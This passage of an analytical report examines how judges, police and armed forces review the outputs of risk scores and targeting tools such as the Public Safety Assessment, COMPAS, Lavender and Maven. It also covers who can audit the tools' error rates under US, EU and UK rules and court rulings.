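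When participants were wrong and the balanced tool was right, they accepted its advice 55% of the time on average. With the dengue-heavy tool, they did so only 12% of the time. Yet the dengue-heavy tool's advice doubled their odds of choosing dengue over a cold, relative to the balanced tool's advice. Over time, they also chose dengue more often before seeing the advice.

The 12% may exaggerate participants' mistakes. They had been told that dengue was very rare, but most of the cases that the dengue-heavy tool got right were dengue. Rejecting that diagnosis was a sensible use of the base rate, but the study scored it as an error. The gradual drift towards dengue seems more relevant to policing, where an officer who sees only flagged cases might come to think that true cases are common. But the study was small and used members of the public, so it is weak evidence about trained officers or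 judges.

### The Dane County trial

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that tools have had at most modest effects on real bail and sentencing decisions. One of the best tests took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a randomly chosen half of first hearings, court commissioners saw the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation based on it. They then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a defendant go without paying.

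*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that showing commissioners the risk scores changed their decisions somewhat. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new offence, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score and 58% when the commissioner did not. But defendants committed new offences in 28% of cases with the score and 27% of cases without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The scores also made no significant difference to violence, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

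The researchers' best guess is that the tool ranked people in Dane County poorly and that cash bail deterred few of them, changing the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even perfect human review could have reduced offending only slightly.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) therefore examined whether the score helped judges pick the right people for bail, whatever effect bail then had. It used interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. Because the court assigned the score at random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would offend if released without bail. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and judges release 750 from each without bail. If 150 of those released offend in the group without the score and 130 in the group with it, judges who saw the score made 20 fewer mistaken releases.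 They also released 620 people who did not offend instead of 600, so 20 fewer people paid bail needlessly. Researchers can thus measure the change in errors without knowing what each person given bail would have done without it.

In Dane County, judges departed from the algorithm's recommendation in 30% of cases when they had not seen it and 25% when they had, but researchers found no significant change in the judges' error rate. An earlier analysis by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the scores made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky.

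Following the tool's recommendations automatically would have imposed more needless bail than the judges did, without clearly reducing mistaken releases. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges working without it imposed bail in 25%. Much of the judges' advantage may therefore come from a more lenient threshold rather than from better predictions about individuals.

### Judges who override the score

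In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) removed the effect of leniency from their study of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they compared the results with what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Judges therefore did worse in the comparison if they released the wrong people, but not simply because they released more people.

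On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% could have done better by choosing at random whom to override.

The better judges overrode the score about as often as the others and used the facts in it in much the same way, but they made better use of other information. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and whether defendants could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After a case in which a defendant on release was arrested for serious violence, they became more likely to jail low-risk defendants. The two groups had similar years of experience, but the better judges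 were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The researchers estimated what jailed defendants would have done if released by extrapolating from the nearly random assignment of judges, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull did in New York. Without this step, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Several other ways of extrapolating gave similar results, which makes the main finding more credible, but it still depends on that assignment.

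People can also override a score to serve an aim that it doesn't account for. In the early 2000s, Virginia courts began using a risk score to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. The scores still affected sentencing, as people just below the cut-off for a recommendation received sentences about 23% shorter than those just above it. But the paper found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

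Judges were especially likely to spare young defendants, who get high risk scores because young people reoffend more. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. It actually rose by 4. Virginia's judges have long been more lenient with young people because they consider them less culpable. In the bail study, by contrast, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial.

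Stevenson and Doleac found that the scores had no effect on racial disparities across Virginia as a whole, but disparities grew in the courts that responded most to them. One reason was that judges in those courts used their discretion more leniently for white defendants with high scores than for Black defendants with the same scores.

### What useful review requires

Reviewers need enough time to find an error. Officers reported spending 20 seconds on some Lavender names. At that rate, one person could approve 1,440 flags in an eight-hour day, compared with 48 at ten minutes each. *What is Human in Judgment?* says the early reports of such quick checks were probably wrong, citing later reporting by the Washington Post. Either way, an agency can support its claim of careful review by publishing how many flags it handles and how many reviewers it has.

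More time for review helps little without independent evidence, such as a recent image of a target or the location of a suspect's phone. The best bail judges improved on the algorithm because they used relevant facts that it did not have.

Reviewers must also be free in practice to reject the tool's output. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. A likely reason is that judges face less blame for a mistake if the tool recommended the decision. The same incentive could discourage an officer from rejecting a tool's flag, since the officer alone would be blamed for a missed attack. If commanders write standing orders that require staff to trust the tool more than its accuracy warrants, the commanders are at fault, and training reviewers to resist automation bias will not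 correct the problem.

Finally, reviewers need to learn when they were wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) explains that seeing the correct answer after each case can help people judge their own accuracy and the tool's. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua reports an experiment in which recruiters given a lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. The more experienced recruiters drove this effect.

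Judges get much poorer feedback because of selective labels. They may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but not about one they jailed needlessly. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that the first kind of mistake has larger consequences for them. Judges learn from this feedback to be stricter, whether or not that makes them more accurate.

An agency can give its reviewers more balanced feedback by mixing in old cases with known outcomes, including flags that turned out to be correct. For military targeting, it would have to do this in exercises. If reviewers reject 80 of 100 flags known to be wrong, their catch rate is 80%, give or take about 8 points. Rejecting a correct flag adds a miss, so the agency can also measure the share of correct flags that reviewers reject.

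## Who has the power to check these figures

The Dutch probation services stopped using OXREC after inspectors read its code and reported their findings to the government. Few decision-support tools have faced a check like that. Such a check requires someone independent of the tool's makers and users who can see the records and make somebody act on the result.

### Seven possible checkers

| Checker | Independence | Access | Power to act |
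|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | None | Model and code, but outcomes only if customers share them | Can repair or withdraw the tool |
| Auditor paid by the vendor | Limited, since the client sets the questions | Whatever the contract allows | Can only advise |
| Agency using the tool | Low, since it chose the tool | Logs and outcomes, often without the code | Can stop using the tool |
| Inspector general or city auditor | Fairly high | The agency's records | Can publish and recommend |
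| Regulator | High | Can demand documents, sometimes code | Can issue orders and often fines |
| Court | High | Whatever the parties submit or the judge orders them to disclose | Can exclude evidence or overturn a decision |
| Outsiders | High | Public records and leaks | Can only publicise |

The vendor has the code and the agency has the records of outcomes, so neither can easily audit the tool alone, and a bad result may hurt both. Paying an outside firm doesn't solve this if the firm accepts the client's definitions. ShotSpotter's maker hired the consultancy Edgeworth Analytics to check its 97% accuracy figure, but Edgeworth, like the company, relied on customers to report errors.

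City auditors have produced some of the best evidence because they can read police records and publish without the vendor's consent. But they usually can't force a police department to follow their advice. Regulators and judges can force a department to act, although a judge has to wait for someone to bring a case. Outsiders depend on luck, as when The Markup found PredPol's forecasts on an unprotected server.

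### Legal reviews of new weapons

Civilian regulators have little authority over targeting tools, so armed forces mostly check their own tools. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires member states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, though Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews of weapons.

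It is debatable whether these reviews must cover decision-support software. A program that ranks buildings doesn't fire anything, so it isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense. But the treaty doesn't define "means or method", and a tool that determines which buildings officers consider is arguably part of how an army attacks. The second reading seems better to me for software like Lavender, whose output led directly to strikes.

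Even under that reading, a review assesses whether an army can use the tool lawfully. It doesn't require a field error rate, and the treaty doesn't oblige a state to publish the result. A review at adoption would also be of little use in judging a tool whose users later lowered the threshold, as an Israeli officer said happened with Lavender.

### Directive 3000.09

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, calls for realistic testing before the military fields autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and for designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, the directive does not extend to software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. Its testing requirement therefore does not apply to that software. They say such software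 has attracted little scrutiny because policymakers wrongly presume that it leaves people in control.

The directive is also only departmental policy, so a defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a Pentagon memo from January 2026 apparently removed the human-judgement requirement for autonomous weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told the armed services committees that federal law does not clearly prohibit AI-enabled weapons from killing without real human control. These concerns are serious, but mostly about weapons that choose their own targets. Even before the memo, the directive did not require a test of tools such as Maven, let alone a field error rate.

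### The Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in combat. The office oversees operational tests, in which troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. These tests come closer to field performance than a developer's own trials, but they happen mostly before full deployment, on targets the organisers chose.

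In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop redundant functions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the effects in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026):

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Weapon programmes on the oversight list | 265 (2024) | 173 (2025) |

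The office had about three programmes per post before the cuts and nearly four in January 2026. Staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programmes, some in areas they did not know well, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. Staff have an interest in the size of their own office, but some of the damage is easier to verify. For example, the office had trouble getting test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

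In a letter published by Senator Warren (2026), members of the armed services committees give a higher starting figure of 126 posts. They also note that the Pentagon expected the reorganisation to save more than $300 million a year, and ask for the analysis behind that estimate. According to the letter, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for buying weapons as of February 2026. Staff told GAO they were concerned that the armed services could use this route to avoid some tests.

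By the end of July 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. They were one of the few ways outsiders could compare a contractor's claims with the results of an official test. The letter's signers accept that some findings must stay classified, but the law requires an unclassified version for Congress.

### Whether adoption has outrun testing

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, argues that armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it. Its legal argument runs roughly as follows:

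1. The laws of war require attackers to verify targets and limit harm to civilians.
2. They can do this only if they can anticipate how their tools will behave.
3. For AI, that knowledge comes mainly from simulations and operational tests, which give only a partial picture.
4. An army that fields a tool before adequate testing therefore lacks information it needs to comply with the law.

The briefing adds that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a tool meant for another. Maven's poor early results in unfamiliar terrain are consistent with this. The briefing calls for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states meet conditions that include reliability and transparency.

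The argument for testing is strong. The case for a moratorium depends partly on how the tool's error rate compares with that of human analysts working alone. The briefing does not make this comparison, because armies do not publish the error rates of human analysts either. If analysts working alone choose more wrong targets, a moratorium could lead to more deaths. But the tool also speeds up strikes, so it could lead to more wrong targets overall even if its error rate per target is lower. An army that wants to use the tool is in the best position to produce the comparison.

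In the August 2026 analysis *Testing the Limits*, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law, examine the language models that armed forces have begun to add to targeting systems. They write that AI companies set most of their own safety standards, and that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover military decision support. A model that does well on a fixed set of questions may do much worse when officers have seconds to judge each of its outputs. Shoker and Dorsey therefore want testers to examine the model together with its data, its users and how fast they work. They also want states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law.

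One of Shoker and Dorsey's examples is a Pentagon report on new software for Maven and an AI assistant. The tools reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an exercise. Shoker and Dorsey say nobody has independently verified this, and that saving time does not amount to better accuracy. The Pentagon centre responsible for the work shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025.

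Other Pentagon figures also describe speed and use. Stanley (2026), the department's AI chief, told Congress in May 2026 that Maven had over 50,000 users and that AI had cut the time to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. These excerpted figures don't show how many targets were wrong.

The missing error rates are only partly a technical problem. According to *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, operators can in principle verify a model's identification of an enemy vehicle and retrain the model if it was wrong, but language models that help with intelligence analysis and planning are harder to validate. Any check also requires a record of when the tool was used. Without one, even an auditor with full security clearance could not calculate an error rate. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the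 Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

Congress has the power to demand a check of these figures. On 16 September 2026 the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI, announced in its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control, Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon or a vendor. The commission can draw attention to the problem, but it cannot pass legislation.

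### The case for secrecy

Armed forces have a good reason not to publish everything. An enemy that knew Maven missed far more tanks in snow could move its own during a snowstorm. Someone trying to avoid suspicion could likewise use details of what makes a person look suspicious.

The argument for keeping error rates secret from an enemy is strongest for miss rates broken down by weather, terrain or type of target. It is weaker for overall precision, because an enemy would learn very little about how to hide if an army disclosed that 12% of last year's flags were wrong. The need for secrecy justifies limiting who sees a figure, but not failing to measure it. Inspectors and members of Congress with security clearance could read the full results, and the public could get a summary after a delay.

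Police can make a similar argument for keeping the exact positions of gunshot sensors secret. It hardly applies to most court scores, because defendants can't change their age or past convictions to get a better result. Secrecy about these scores mainly protects the vendor's product from competitors.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover a tool like Lavender. Its rules for police and court tools depend on what each tool does.

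Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned tools that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. It still allows software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban would probably cover a list of likely offenders based only on age, address and family background, but not every reoffending score. It generally doesn't cover forecasts about places. The Act also prohibits police from using live face recognition in public spaces, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or stopping an imminent attack.

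The EU's AI Act classes many other tools as "high-risk", including scores for reoffending and most systems that identify people by their faces. It requires these tools to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number. Providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for users. In most cases, providers assess their own compliance. The high-risk list does not name forecasts of where crime will occur or gunshot sensors.

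The EU's AI Act requires providers to monitor how a high-risk tool performs after sale, which is the closest it comes to requiring a field error rate. But this duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data from police, which may be the data needed to tell whether a flag was right. Police tools are listed in a non-public section of the EU's register, so outsiders may not know which ones to ask about. Regulators can demand documentation and, under certain conditions, source code.

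These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the tools they already use comply. For now, the Act requires neither a test result nor a field error rate for most of these tools.

### American and British rules

No general US federal law sets accuracy standards for the tools that city police and state courts use. A 2025 White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to keep monitoring it afterward. Officials can waive these requirements, and national security systems are exempt. The annual revalidation of PATTERN, the federal prison score, is stricter because Congress requires it by law and it compares scores with later arrests.

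Some states go further:

- California requires pretrial agencies to validate their risk scores at least every three years, for both accuracy and bias. This comes fairly close to a field error rate, although outcomes are still missing for people who stay in jail.
- Washington requires agencies to test face recognition in operational conditions before they use it for decisions with legal effects. They must also explain how they will deal with independently measured error rates above 1%. This is a test before use, but a more realistic one than most.
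- Idaho opens the records behind pretrial risk scores to public inspection and bars their makers from claiming trade secrecy. It gives outsiders the means to check a score but does not require anyone to do so.

Lawsuits can lead to an audit. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of a face recognition match, the city agreed in a 2024 settlement not to arrest people on a match alone, and to review earlier cases in which police had used face recognition to obtain arrest warrants.

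British police work mainly under general laws on data protection, human rights and equality, none of which sets a maximum error rate. The data protection regulator can order a force to change its practice, while the police inspectorate can only recommend changes. In the most important ruling, *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court held that the police had a duty to check even though the manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. *Bridges* obliges forces to take reasonable steps to look for bias, which they can do by testing the software before use and continuing to monitor it, but it does not oblige them to publish a field error rate.

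### *Loomis* and trade secrecy

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and the judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company that made COMPAS treated the formula as a trade secret.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the facts used to calculate his COMPAS risk scores, many of which came from his own answers and public records, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. But the court ruled that a score cannot determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing scores to include warnings that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet validated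 it for Wisconsin's population, and that studies had raised questions about its treatment of minorities.

The ruling's reasoning has a gap, because checking the inputs can reveal a wrong conviction count but not a formula that gives the right count the wrong weight. No defendant who checked only his own answers would have found OXREC's swapped formulas. The ruling also allows a tool to be used without a field error rate or a local test, as long as there is a warning that no local test exists.

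Later rulings have often given defendants more power to check these tools. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a man on probation was entitled to see his full risk assessment, not just a summary. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose information about a facial recognition search, including the software's error rates. In *People v. Hardy* (2021), a California appeals court held that the trial judge should have examined whether ShotSpotter evidence was scientifically reliable before admitting it.

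In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a New York parole case, a federal court ordered COMPAS's maker to give material about the tool to the prisoners' expert under a protective order. Such an order addresses the trade-secret objection by restricting who can see the material, but it also generally prevents the expert from sharing it. The next prisoner who wants to challenge a score may therefore have to go to court for the same documents.
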